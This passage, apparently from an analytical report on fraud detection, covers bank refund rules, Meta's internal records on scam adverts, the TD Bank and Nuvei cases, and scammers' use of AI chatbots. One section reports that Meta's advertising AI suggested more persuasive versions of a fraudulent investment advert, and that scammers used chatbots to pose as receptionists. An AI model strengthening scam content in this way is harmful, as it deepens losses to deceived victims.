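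Company figures suggest that the problem is large. The security company CrowdStrike said in August 2025 that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in twelve months, up 220 per cent on the previous year. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. CrowdStrike counted successful infiltrations, while Amazon counted applicants it had rejected, so a ratio of the two would be meaningless.

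### Why the cases do not give a detection rate

The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" means that no public account establishes the answer.

| Case | Check that failed | First flag | Who raised it | Delay | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, €95m | Chairman and head of finance | Suspicious transfers | Probably BPI, but Reuters credits Fideuram | About two days after the first transfer | 56–62%, including frozen money |
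| Larger Italian case, €23.8m | Bank manager | Unknown | Unknown; the bank later complained to prosecutors | Unknown | Part |
| Smaller Italian case, about €2m | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the bank later complained to prosecutors | Unknown | Part |
| Arup, HK$200m | Employee on a video call | Question to head office | The employee | About a week | Unknown |
| Singapore, US$499,000 | Finance director on a video call | Request for a second payment | The finance director | Days at most | 100% |
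| KnowBe4 | Interviews and background check | Malicious software on the laptop | Security software | Almost immediate once the laptop was in use | No reported loss |
| Secureworks case | Hiring process | Poor performance, then a ransom demand | The employer, then the worker | About four months | Unknown |
| Chapman's laptop farm | Hiring processes at 309 companies | Unknown | Unknown | Up to three years for the whole scheme | Unknown |

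Counting the rows in which a company's system noticed first would not give a detection rate. That rate would have to include every deception that got past a human check, even those that a monitor stopped quietly or that nobody discovered, and newspapers rarely report either kind.

Suppose 100 deceptions fool someone. Monitors flag 60 in time, people discover another 30 too late, and 10 remain hidden. If newspapers report 3 of the 60 flagged in time and 15 of the 30 discovered too late, the share flagged in time will be 17 per cent among published cases (3 of 18), although the true share is 60 per cent.

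Companies that sell security have the opposite incentive, which is to publicise their successes more than their failures. If they publish 12 of their successes and 3 of their failures, their success rate appears to be 80 per cent. KnowBe4 deserves credit for disclosing that it hired the worker, but a company that trains people to avoid cyberattacks would probably have been less eager to describe one who had stayed for three years.

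Large cases also attract more attention, and they may be unusually easy or difficult to detect. A transfer of €42.6 million can justify urgent calls between banks in several countries, while a bank may handle a £2,000 scam automatically. A very large loss may also be public because the usual flags failed. The recovery rate at Fideuram is therefore a poor guide to a small firm's chances of recovering money it paid on a false invoice.

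The timing of publication adds another bias. Fideuram's loss stayed private for seven months, and the other two Italian bank cases surfaced immediately after it became public. Similar cases could still be undisclosed. Some published cases may also look different once a court releases its evidence, as the disagreement over BPI's role shows.

To calculate a detection rate, a bank or employer would have to record every deception it confirmed, including those it stopped, and when each was first flagged. It would also have to estimate how many cases it never discovered, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample of payments or remote employees that no system had flagged.

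## Changes in the law: what happened when intermediaries had to pay

A change in liability can offer some evidence of whether companies would catch more deceptions if missing them cost more, because it gives the same companies a new reason to act. Individual cases can't show this. On 7 October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and payment companies to refund many victims of APP fraud, whether or not they had done so before.

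### Who pays under the British rule

Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code from 2019. The victim's bank paid the refund, generally without any contribution from the bank that received the money. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses and most other firms refunded 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the new rule, commissioned the evaluation.

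Under the new rule, the victim claims from their own bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours and normally pay the refund within five business days. The receiving bank then reimburses it for half. If the victim's bank needs more information, it can pause the five-day limit, but it must close the claim within 35 business days.

The rule covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. A bank doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

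The rule leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers within one bank. It also generally leaves out transfers between a victim's own accounts.

If the building firm in the invoice scam has nine employees and a low enough turnover, its bank must refund the £23,000, less any deduction, and the student's bank pays half of the refund. If it has ten employees, neither bank has to pay. The second bank in the chain and the cryptocurrency exchange owe nothing in either case, although they too had a chance to freeze the money.

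The rule therefore changed some companies' incentives much more than others. The receiving bank's share of a refundable loss rose from nothing to half, and so did the share of a sending bank that had never given refunds. But a sending bank that already refunded most victims now pays a smaller share, which slightly weakens its reason to stop a payment. In theory, the largest improvements should be in monitoring incoming money and at firms outside the old code.

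### How much money victims got back

In the first year, firms refunded £173 million, or 88 per cent of the losses that qualified, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The rate was still 88 per cent by the first quarter of 2026, when total refunds had reached £316 million, according to its *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

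That rate is high partly because it leaves out claims that the firms judged ineligible. Customers made about 269,000 claims in the first year, of which 188,000 were in scope. Broader measures give lower rates.

| Losses included | Share refunded before the rule | Share refunded after |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that firms judged refundable (PSR) | No comparable figure | 88% |
| Confirmed scams over Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
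| All APP fraud, including larger businesses and payments abroad (UK Finance) | 62% in 2023, 56% in 2024 | 61% in 2025 |

The last row makes the improvement look doubtful. Banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million in losses that UK Finance counted for 2025, or 61 per cent, a slightly smaller share than in 2023. Part of the reason is that investment scams, which have a low refund rate, grew from 23 to 38 per cent of losses. But if each type of scam had kept its 2023 refund rate, banks would still have returned about 61 per cent of 2025 losses. The refund rate for purchase scams rose from 65 to 78 per cent, while that for investment scams fell from 55 to 48 per cent.

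Both sources could still be right. UK Finance's cases for 2025 include scams that happened before the rule took effect and payments it doesn't cover. The rule probably helped most where refunds had been rare. Frontier Economics found that the refund rate rose from 16 to 35 per cent at firms outside the old code, and from 64 to 73 per cent at firms that had already given refunds.

A victim's chance of a refund still depends heavily on their bank. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it judged the customer negligent, while others rejected none for that reason. Firms classed from 2 to 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable.

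Customers can challenge a refusal at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which overturns around 30 per cent of disputed refusals at several major banks, according to Pouget's *APP Fraud in the Spotlight*. That figure also covers other kinds of fraud, and customers with strong cases may be more likely to complain.

### Whether there was less fraud

Frontier Economics estimates that losses over Faster Payments were 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance reported a rise because it counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays.

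To compare recent months fairly with earlier ones, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months. That leaves out many investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report. The 21 per cent fall is therefore weak evidence about the type of scam that costs victims the most.

The differences between firms fit the theory better than the overall fall does. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some didn't improve at all. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve in the next anyway, but chance is unlikely to account for all the difference. Before the rule, the rate of fraud received at smaller firms was 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance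 Data Released by PSR*.

A before-and-after comparison is still weak evidence, because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no similar group to compare them with. Losses were also falling before anyone had to pay. PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026) puts them at £145 million in the first half of 2024, down 18 per cent from a year earlier. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, whose final version came out in December 2023, or losses may have fallen for other reasons.

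In October 2024, at almost the same time as the rule, payee-name checks spread to more firms and banks gained new powers to delay payments, which could make the estimate too high. But better AI tools and growth in online payments might have increased fraud without the rule, in which case the estimate is too low.

In the interviews, one firm outside the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection models, payment holds and checks on incoming money. The firm lost about half as much as it had forecast. Firms that already gave refunds were more likely to say the rule had sped up existing plans, especially for finding money mules.

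The difference was less clear when Frontier Economics counted the measures that firms had significantly strengthened. Firms outside the code had strengthened about eight on average, and the others about seven. But six of the 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 others.

Publicity affected banks less than liability did. The PSR began publishing large banks' fraud and refund records in 2023, but banks used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the worst performers lost more customers.

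### Mule accounts and payments outside the rule

It is unclear whether receiving banks closed more mule accounts, because no published count covers the periods both before and after the rule. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen suspicious accounts faster and made new accounts harder to open. UK Finance says its members' data showed 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025, but gives no earlier figure.

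Sending banks recovered 16 per cent of the value of refundable claims from receiving banks. Large banks that had refunded victims under the old code recovered 19 per cent, and small firms recovered 5 to 6 per cent. Banks therefore funded most of the refunds themselves, and the fraudsters kept what they had stolen. There are no earlier recovery rates to show whether this was an improvement.

Fewer firms reported new measures to stop stolen money moving on to the next account. One would expect this, because the next bank in the chain doesn't have to pay any of the refund. One small payment company complained that the fraudsters it blocked opened accounts elsewhere, because firms still share too little information in real time.

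Losses grew for several kinds of payment that the rule doesn't cover. The figures for payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges are Frontier Economics' estimates, and those for transfers within one bank come from UK Finance.

| Type of payment | Losses 2023 | Losses 2025 | Number 2023 | Number 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, from personal accounts | £21m | £60m | 3,200 claims | 11,900 claims |
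| To cryptocurrency exchanges | £59m | £153m | 22,000 claims | 52,000 claims |
| Within one bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | 1,646 payments | 17,959 payments |

Losses on payments abroad are the best evidence that fraud moved. They were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled as firms prepared for the rule and began to apply it. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, that increase would offset more than half of the £73 million fall elsewhere.

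The case is weaker for cryptocurrency, because cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the PSR finalised the rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect. Which?, the British consumer group, pointed to a 269 per cent jump in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank in 2025, but the average payment was only about £510, so the amount stolen remained small.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends largely on how much fraud it pushed abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the benefit increases by £18 million. If the rule also caused all the growth in fraud abroad, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still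 expects a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, but it couldn't measure by how much.

### Delayed payments and closed accounts

A firm that must refund victims has a stronger reason to interrupt payments, including legitimate ones. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Before then, they had to complete it by the end of the next business day. If a delay costs the customer interest or late fees, the bank has to cover them, so it bears at least part of the harm from a false alarm.

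Eight of the 23 firms in Frontier Economics' data reported introducing holds or pauses for risky payments. One told interviewers it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But firms gave no comparable figures for how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. The extra spending on monitoring is therefore much better documented than the harm to legitimate customers.

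Before the rule began, the PSR expected delays and extra checks to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics left this cost out of its calculation. Subtracting it from the final range above would give a range from a £29 million loss to a £2 million gain. This range would still exclude the emotional harm the rule prevented, which may be considerable, since 85 per cent of scam victims in a PSR survey reported lasting effects.

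Small businesses may suffer most from a hold, because a late payment can mean unpaid staff or a missed delivery. Extra checks can also make customers abandon a payment. One payment provider saw the share of customers who completed a payment fall by about 10 percentage points after a bank began asking them to use a card reader for their first payment to a shop. The figure reflects a change at only one bank, and the provider had an interest in removing such checks.

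Freezing or closing an account does more harm than delaying a payment, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. A consumer organisation described a victim with very limited mobility who depended on online banking and lost access to it. Frontier Economics sees a limited risk of customers losing banking services, but bases this partly on large banks' assurances that their controls had barely changed.

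Other signs suggest that most customers tolerated the checks. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12 per cent in the rule's first year. But these signs are weak evidence about the small group whose accounts were frozen by mistake.

Some small payment companies also struggled with the cost of refunds. For most firms, this cost fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue, but for one it rose by 2.6 per cent. Tred, a British financial technology company, left the payments market in early 2025 and named the rule as a major reason.

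### Whether refunds make customers careless

Protection may encourage people to take risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. A customer who expects a refund might ignore a warning or pay a suspicious seller. The £100 deduction is meant to discourage this. It would be about 15 per cent of the average purchase scam loss of £671.

So far there is little evidence of such carelessness. Only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and only half of victims sought a refund. People can hardly take more risks because of a rule they don't know about, although this could change as awareness grows.

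Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because customers had not been careful enough. This figure may understate carelessness, since firms said this ground for rejection was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. The number of low-value purchase scams also rose in spring and summer 2025. Carelessness would probably appear first in these scams, but fraudsters moving to smaller scams could also explain the rise.

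Some customers also pretend to be victims. In a survey of 18 firms, suspected cases rose from an average of 1,500 a quarter to 2,600 after the rule took effect, while their value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Medium-sized and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value for this reason, but Frontier Economics notes that the true level of false claims is uncertain because they are hard to prove false.

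### How other countries divide the loss

Britain is unusual in making two payment companies share the refund even if neither did anything wrong. Other systems cover fewer scams or require evidence that a company failed in its duties.

| Place | Who pays when a deceived customer makes the payment | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving banks, half each, unless an exception applies | Higher refund rates at some firms; less fraud within the rule, more outside it |
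| Singapore | Usually the customer | Scam losses fell in early 2026, but the liability rules don't cover most scams |
| Australia | A bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties, if the victim wins a claim | Losses rose in 2025, before the duties for each industry were in place |
| European Union | The bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank; a platform may have to repay the bank | None, because the new rules can't apply before 2027 |
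| United States | Usually the customer, with some refunds for impersonation scams on Zelle | No national refund rate comparable to Britain's |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which a fraudster obtains a customer's login details and makes the payment. If the bank neglected a duty, such as sending transaction alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework would not help the bookkeeper, who made the payment personally.

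Singapore has a different tool for customers who believe the fraudster. Since July 2025, police who reasonably believe that someone will send money to a scammer have been able to order banks to restrict that person's account for 30 days at a time. This takes the decision away from the deceived customer, but it also lets the state stop adults from spending their own money, so a mistaken order could do serious harm.

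Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. It can require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, with fines of more than A$50 million for serious breaches. Victims have no automatic right to a refund. A company that can show it took reasonable steps may owe nothing, which leaves victims with more to prove.

EU negotiators agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Under the agreement, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it may have to repay a bank that has refunded the victim. This would give banks a financial reason to report fraudulent adverts promptly and platforms a financial reason to act on the reports.

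American federal law protects consumers when someone else makes an electronic transfer without their permission, but generally not when a fraudster persuades them to make the transfer themselves. Since 2023 Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impersonation scams. In December 2024 the federal consumer regulator sued Zelle's operator and three banks over fraud on the network, but it dropped the case three months later.

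The rules for business payments can discourage bans from reviewing their own warnings. Studco, an American building-products company, sent more than $550,000 to a fraudster posing as its steel supplier. The receiving credit union's software had warned that the name and account number didn't match, but nobody reviewed the warnings. In March 2025 an appeals court ruled that the credit union was not liable because it had not actually known about the mismatch. If someone had read the warnings, the credit union might have had to pay.

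### Whether platforms and phone companies should pay too

UK Finance, which represents British banks, wants platforms and phone companies to contribute money and face enforceable duties, and says voluntary measures have produced inconsistent results. Platforms can remove a fraudulent advert before anyone sees it, whereas a bank can act only after the victim has started to pay. The consumer group Which? also blames platforms, and says delays to rules on fraudulent adverts under Britain's Online Safety Act will leave consumers unprotected until 2027 at the earliest.

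Technology companies reply that a platform sees the advert or message but not the payment, so it often can't tell whether anyone lost money. They add that responsibility is hard to divide when the victim met the fraudster on one service, moved to another and paid weeks later. Technology trade groups also objected that the EU's plan conflicts with the Digital Services Act, which bars governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

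These are good reasons not to make a platform pay automatically for every scam that began there. They are less convincing once a bank or user has reported an advert, because the platform knows what to examine and can remove it without seeing the payment. The EU's design avoids much of the difficulty by tying liability to that knowledge, as long as platforms can't avoid liability by making reports hard to submit.

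Dividing the same loss among more companies, however, gives each bank less reason to stop a suspicious payment. If a platform paid a third, each bank's share would fall from half to a third. With the earlier figures of a £2,323 loss and a £10 false alarm, a bank would need a fraud probability of 1.3 per cent to justify stopping a payment, up from 0.9 per cent. Fining platforms that ignore reports would give them a reason to act without reducing what the banks have to pay.

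## Internal documents and court records: how companies choose what to stop

When a fraudulent advert stays online or a mule account stays open, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company missed the fraud or noticed it and did nothing. A company that misses fraud needs better data or software, while one that ignores its own flags needs a stronger reason to act. Internal emails, budgets and plans can show which happened, and leaks and court cases have made some of them public.

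### Meta's flagged advertisers

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in an article reprinted with its sequels in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10 per cent of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts, those with clear signs of fraud, every day, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

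Meta's systems had already flagged many of the advertisers responsible. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions.

Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted view of its work, and it disputes several of the main points.

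| What Reuters found in the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of revenue in 2024 | The estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts; the true figure was lower, but Meta has not given it |
| Suspected fraudsters paid higher prices | The aim was to make them less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly |
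| The team vetting suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Leaders decided to vet advertisers more strictly only when regulators were about to act | This is not company policy |

Meta also failed to act on warnings from people. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, but staff found that only 23 per cent broke the company's rules. Better detection software would not have stopped the rest, because Meta's rules allowed them.

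Horwitz also tested the system by buying adverts that offered an implausible return of 10 per cent a week. Meta's advertising tool used AI to suggest ten more versions, including one that promised "a steady weekly income". Horwitz declined them, but the original adverts reached more than 20,000 users. The test shows that a platform's own AI can make a dubious offer more persuasive, though one test can't establish how often this happens.

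### What the 95 per cent rule implies

Under the threshold rule, waiting for 95 per cent certainty before banning an advertiser makes sense only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent advertiser in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

Suppose Meta's software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If those estimates are accurate, 90 of them are fraudsters and 10 are honest. The rule bans none of them, which spares the 10 honest businesses but lets the 90 fraudsters keep advertising.

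That ratio describes the rule but doesn't prove what anyone at Meta intended, because very different companies could arrive at the same threshold. If a wrongful ban cost £10 in complaints and staff time, and advertisers brought in no revenue, a 95 per cent threshold would suit a company that expected to bear 53p of the harm from each fraudster. If each advertiser instead brought in £50, the same threshold would suit a company that expected to bear about £53. The second company expects to bear a hundred times as much of the harm, but the £50 it would lose by banning each fraudster offsets most of its reason to act.

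Meta might also have set a high threshold to protect small businesses that depend on its adverts, or because its staff didn't trust the software's estimates. The alternative to a ban was a higher price, which may already have prevented some of the harm. If so, a ban would add less benefit, which would justify a higher threshold.

The higher prices are harder to interpret. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform that can charge suspects more has a stronger reason to keep them. Revenue fell slightly in Meta's tests, which suggests that the policy was not a way to make money overall, but each suspect who stayed was worth more to Meta than before.

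### How much revenue Meta would give up

Documents in which staff discuss money directly are better evidence of motive. Meta's 0.15 per cent limit on lost revenue came to about $135 million for the half-year, including revenue lost when honest adverts were blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion and noted that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

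The limit may have been less strict than it sounds. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a much larger change than the 0.15 per cent limit. The plan and the limit could be compatible if other teams were making most of the cut, or if honest advertisers would buy most of the ad space that scammers left.

The clearest evidence that Meta could have stopped more scams comes from its advertising business in China. About 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content, until a special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then paused the team's work and later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. One document links the pause to a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief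 executive). Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month. Most of the spending came through accounts with special protection from enforcement. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large advertising partners that controlled them, and another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Meta says these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts. If the exchange is accurate, Meta had detected the violations and knew which partners were involved, but decided that punishing them would cost too much.

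Taiwan changed that calculation by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every scam advert from an advertiser whose identity Meta had not verified. Staff worked out that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. It had been unwilling to verify all advertisers worldwide, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29 per cent in the places that required it. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked adverts more often in other countries, moving some of the harm there. A national fine can therefore change what a platform does but reduce fraud by less worldwide than in that country.

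### What has happened since the reports

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing Reuters, and the European Commission asked the company how it manages scam adverts. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first American state to bring such a suit. The state alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraud and helped advertisers reach vulnerable people, and it seeks penalties and an order to change the company's practices (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

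Meta calls that suit "unfounded". *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the company says it has removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year and verifies more of its advertisers. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion scam adverts shown a day, because one advert can be shown millions of times before Meta removes it.

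Section 230, the law Congress used to override the Prodigy decision, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, so a major legal question is whether Meta can be liable at all. The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing Meta, argues that the law doesn't give the company sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Rhode Island's emphasis on how Meta itself designs and targets adverts may help the state avoid a Section 230 defence. The claims in these lawsuits are still allegations.

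### TD Bank: transactions that nobody checked

The facts are firmer in the case of TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, because the bank admitted them in a detailed statement that forms part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024). It pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate reports and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme.

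From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automatic checks for money laundering left out 92 per cent of its transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 per cent of the total value. Many were low-risk, and the bank may have screened some of them separately for payment fraud, but the system could not raise a money-laundering alert on any of them.

A better detector would not have solved this problem. If dirty money had been spread evenly by value, a system that caught 80 per cent of the dirty money in the transactions it examined would have caught only 21 per cent overall. The threshold rule doesn't apply to the transactions the system didn't examine, because the bank never estimated how suspicious they were.

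One group moved about $123 million through the bank using shell companies. Years earlier, the bank had switched off a rule that flagged large cash deposits by businesses. That rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the group's main account. The bank missed this activity because it had chosen to switch off the rule, not because the activity was hard to spot.

In other cases, the bank detected the problem and failed to act. A network run by Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through the bank's branches, much of it in cash. When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied that it "100% is". Reports in 2020 repeatedly highlighted the network's unusual transactions, but they went to only one senior compliance officer, who didn't read them carefully because she thought other managers received them too. Overstretched reviewers also told some branches to stop sending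 reports about customers those branches had already reported.

Even after the bank decided to close an account, closing it could take months. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

To fix the gaps in its money-laundering controls, TD Bank would have had to spend money on staff and technology and cause customers some inconvenience. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 per cent. Employees had proposed closing the largest gap as early as 2012, and senior compliance staff knew about it. The savings look unwise in hindsight, since the criminal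 case alone cost the bank and its parent about $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

### Zelle: knowing about fraud in general

The case over Zelle, the American payment network, concerns less specific knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, in August 2025 after the federal consumer regulator dropped its own case.

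James alleges that the company knew for years that criminals were exploiting Zelle, ignored warnings from inside and outside, and failed to adopt available safeguards. She puts consumers' losses at more than $1 billion. In her account, acting would have made the service less convenient and slowed its growth. This differs from the allegation that a company flagged a particular fraudster and let the payments continue. An operator can know that fraud is rising without being able to tell which payments are fraudulent, although it could still add warnings or delays for all risky payments.

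Zelle calls the suit a political stunt and says scams start with criminals manipulating people long before any money moves. Early Warning Services says fraud and scams account for only 0.02 per cent of transactions, according to Payment Expert (2026). That base rate, one payment in 5,000, doesn't show how many of those payments the company could have stopped, since a network with very little fraud may still miss nearly all of it.

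On 20 July 2026 a New York judge allowed nearly all of the case to proceed. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and did not find that the company had broken the law (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Early Warning Services plans to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud*, 2026). If the case continues, each side will be able to demand internal documents from the other. The company's documents could show whether it lacked the means to identify scams or had the means and decided not to use them.

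### Nuvei: a client its own staff called "very bad"

Payment processors, which connect merchants to the card networks, are supposed to vet merchants before accepting them and watch for signs of fraud, such as an unusual number of disputed charges. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection regulator, accused the Canadian processor Nuvei of serving merchants it knew, or should have known, were breaking the law.

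According to the FTC's *Nuvei Complaint* (2026), Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, which used fake virus warnings to sell computer repairs. Nuvei's written policies banned this kind of merchant. Its underwriters, who assess the risk of new clients, called the scheme "very bad", according to the *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026). *Nuvei agrees to monitoring, US$4.85M fine in FTC settlement* (Brownell, 2026) reports that staff also sent evidence to the chief operating officer, who allegedly pressed them to process more of Reimage's payments.

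Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, stop serving certain high-risk merchants and monitor its clients more strictly. Because the case was settled, no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, Nuvei failed to act, and dropping Reimage would mainly have cost Nuvei its fees.

At an assumed rate of 5 per cent, the fees would have been about $1.6 million. A processor that expected to pay $4.85 million if caught would then have expected to profit from keeping the client as long as it put the chance of being caught below about one in three. The real calculation is less clear, because the settlement also covers other merchants and Nuvei must pay for stricter monitoring.

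A judge did establish the facts in a similar case. In May 2026 a federal court found the processor Cliq in contempt of a 2015 order meant to stop it from enabling fraud. Cliq had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on Mastercard's list of high-risk businesses and had failed to investigate clear warning signs, according to the FTC (2026). The court ordered Cliq and two executives to pay $6.5 million. *FTC Says Payments Co. Should Pay $53M For Violating Deal* (Ruscoe, 2026) reported that the FTC had asked for over $52.9 million.

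Ferguson and Meador, the FTC's chairman and one of its commissioners, argue that processors should be liable only if they knew about the fraud, should have known or deliberately avoided finding out. If processors had to pay for every dishonest merchant, they might refuse to serve new businesses. That concern is reasonable, but a rule based on knowledge can also reward a company for not looking, as in the Studco case. The words "should have known" reduce this danger only if regulators can show what a careful company would have noticed. Money-laundering law addresses the danger more directly by requiring banks to monitor transactions, so TD Bank's failure to monitor them was itself part of the offence.

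### Why the surviving records look so bad

Internal records rarely become public when a company acts on its fraud warnings and stops the fraud. Prosecutors demand documents when they suspect a crime, and employees are more likely to leak documents that trouble them. The cases that do become public therefore prove that companies sometimes ignore strong warnings, but they can't show how often this happens.

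The choice of documents within a case adds to the problem. Regulators quote the messages that support their complaints, and reporters may have only part of the file. This is less of a problem with TD Bank's admissions because the bank accepted them as accurate, but they too describe the worst parts of its programme.

Companies that measure fraud carefully can also look worse than those that don't. Meta's 10.1 per cent figure exists because its staff tried to estimate the problem. A competitor that never made such an estimate would have nothing comparable to leak, even if its platform carried more fraud. If executives conclude that not measuring is safer, detection will get worse.

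Comparisons within one company are more reliable because the same selection bias affects both sides. The share of banned advertising from China fell by half while Meta's special team was working and rose again afterwards. That is useful evidence whatever other platforms were doing. To learn how common such choices are, regulators would need the same records from companies with no known scandal, including how many flags each company raised, how many it acted on and how long it took.

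## AI companies' reports: what their monitoring adds and where no later check exists

Banks and payment processors usually first see a scam when money is about to move. The companies whose AI models write the scammer's messages may see it earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on the misuse they find. These reports describe selected cases, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company considers notable and novel rather than typical.

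### What scammers use the models for

Scammers mostly ask AI for help with routine tasks. The networks described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, mainly used ChatGPT to translate chats, write messages and fill social media accounts with content. The Myanmar group also used it to assign desks and dormitory places.

Even dull requests can reveal a whole scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, nicknamed "Date Bait", that began with paid adverts aimed at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, a "mentor" set them tasks that required larger and larger payments by bank transfer or digital wallet, ending with the largest, which the scammers called the "kill".

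They also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim, the state of the conversation and the amount they hoped to take. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI converts one demand, for 20.5 million rupiah, to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $1,200.

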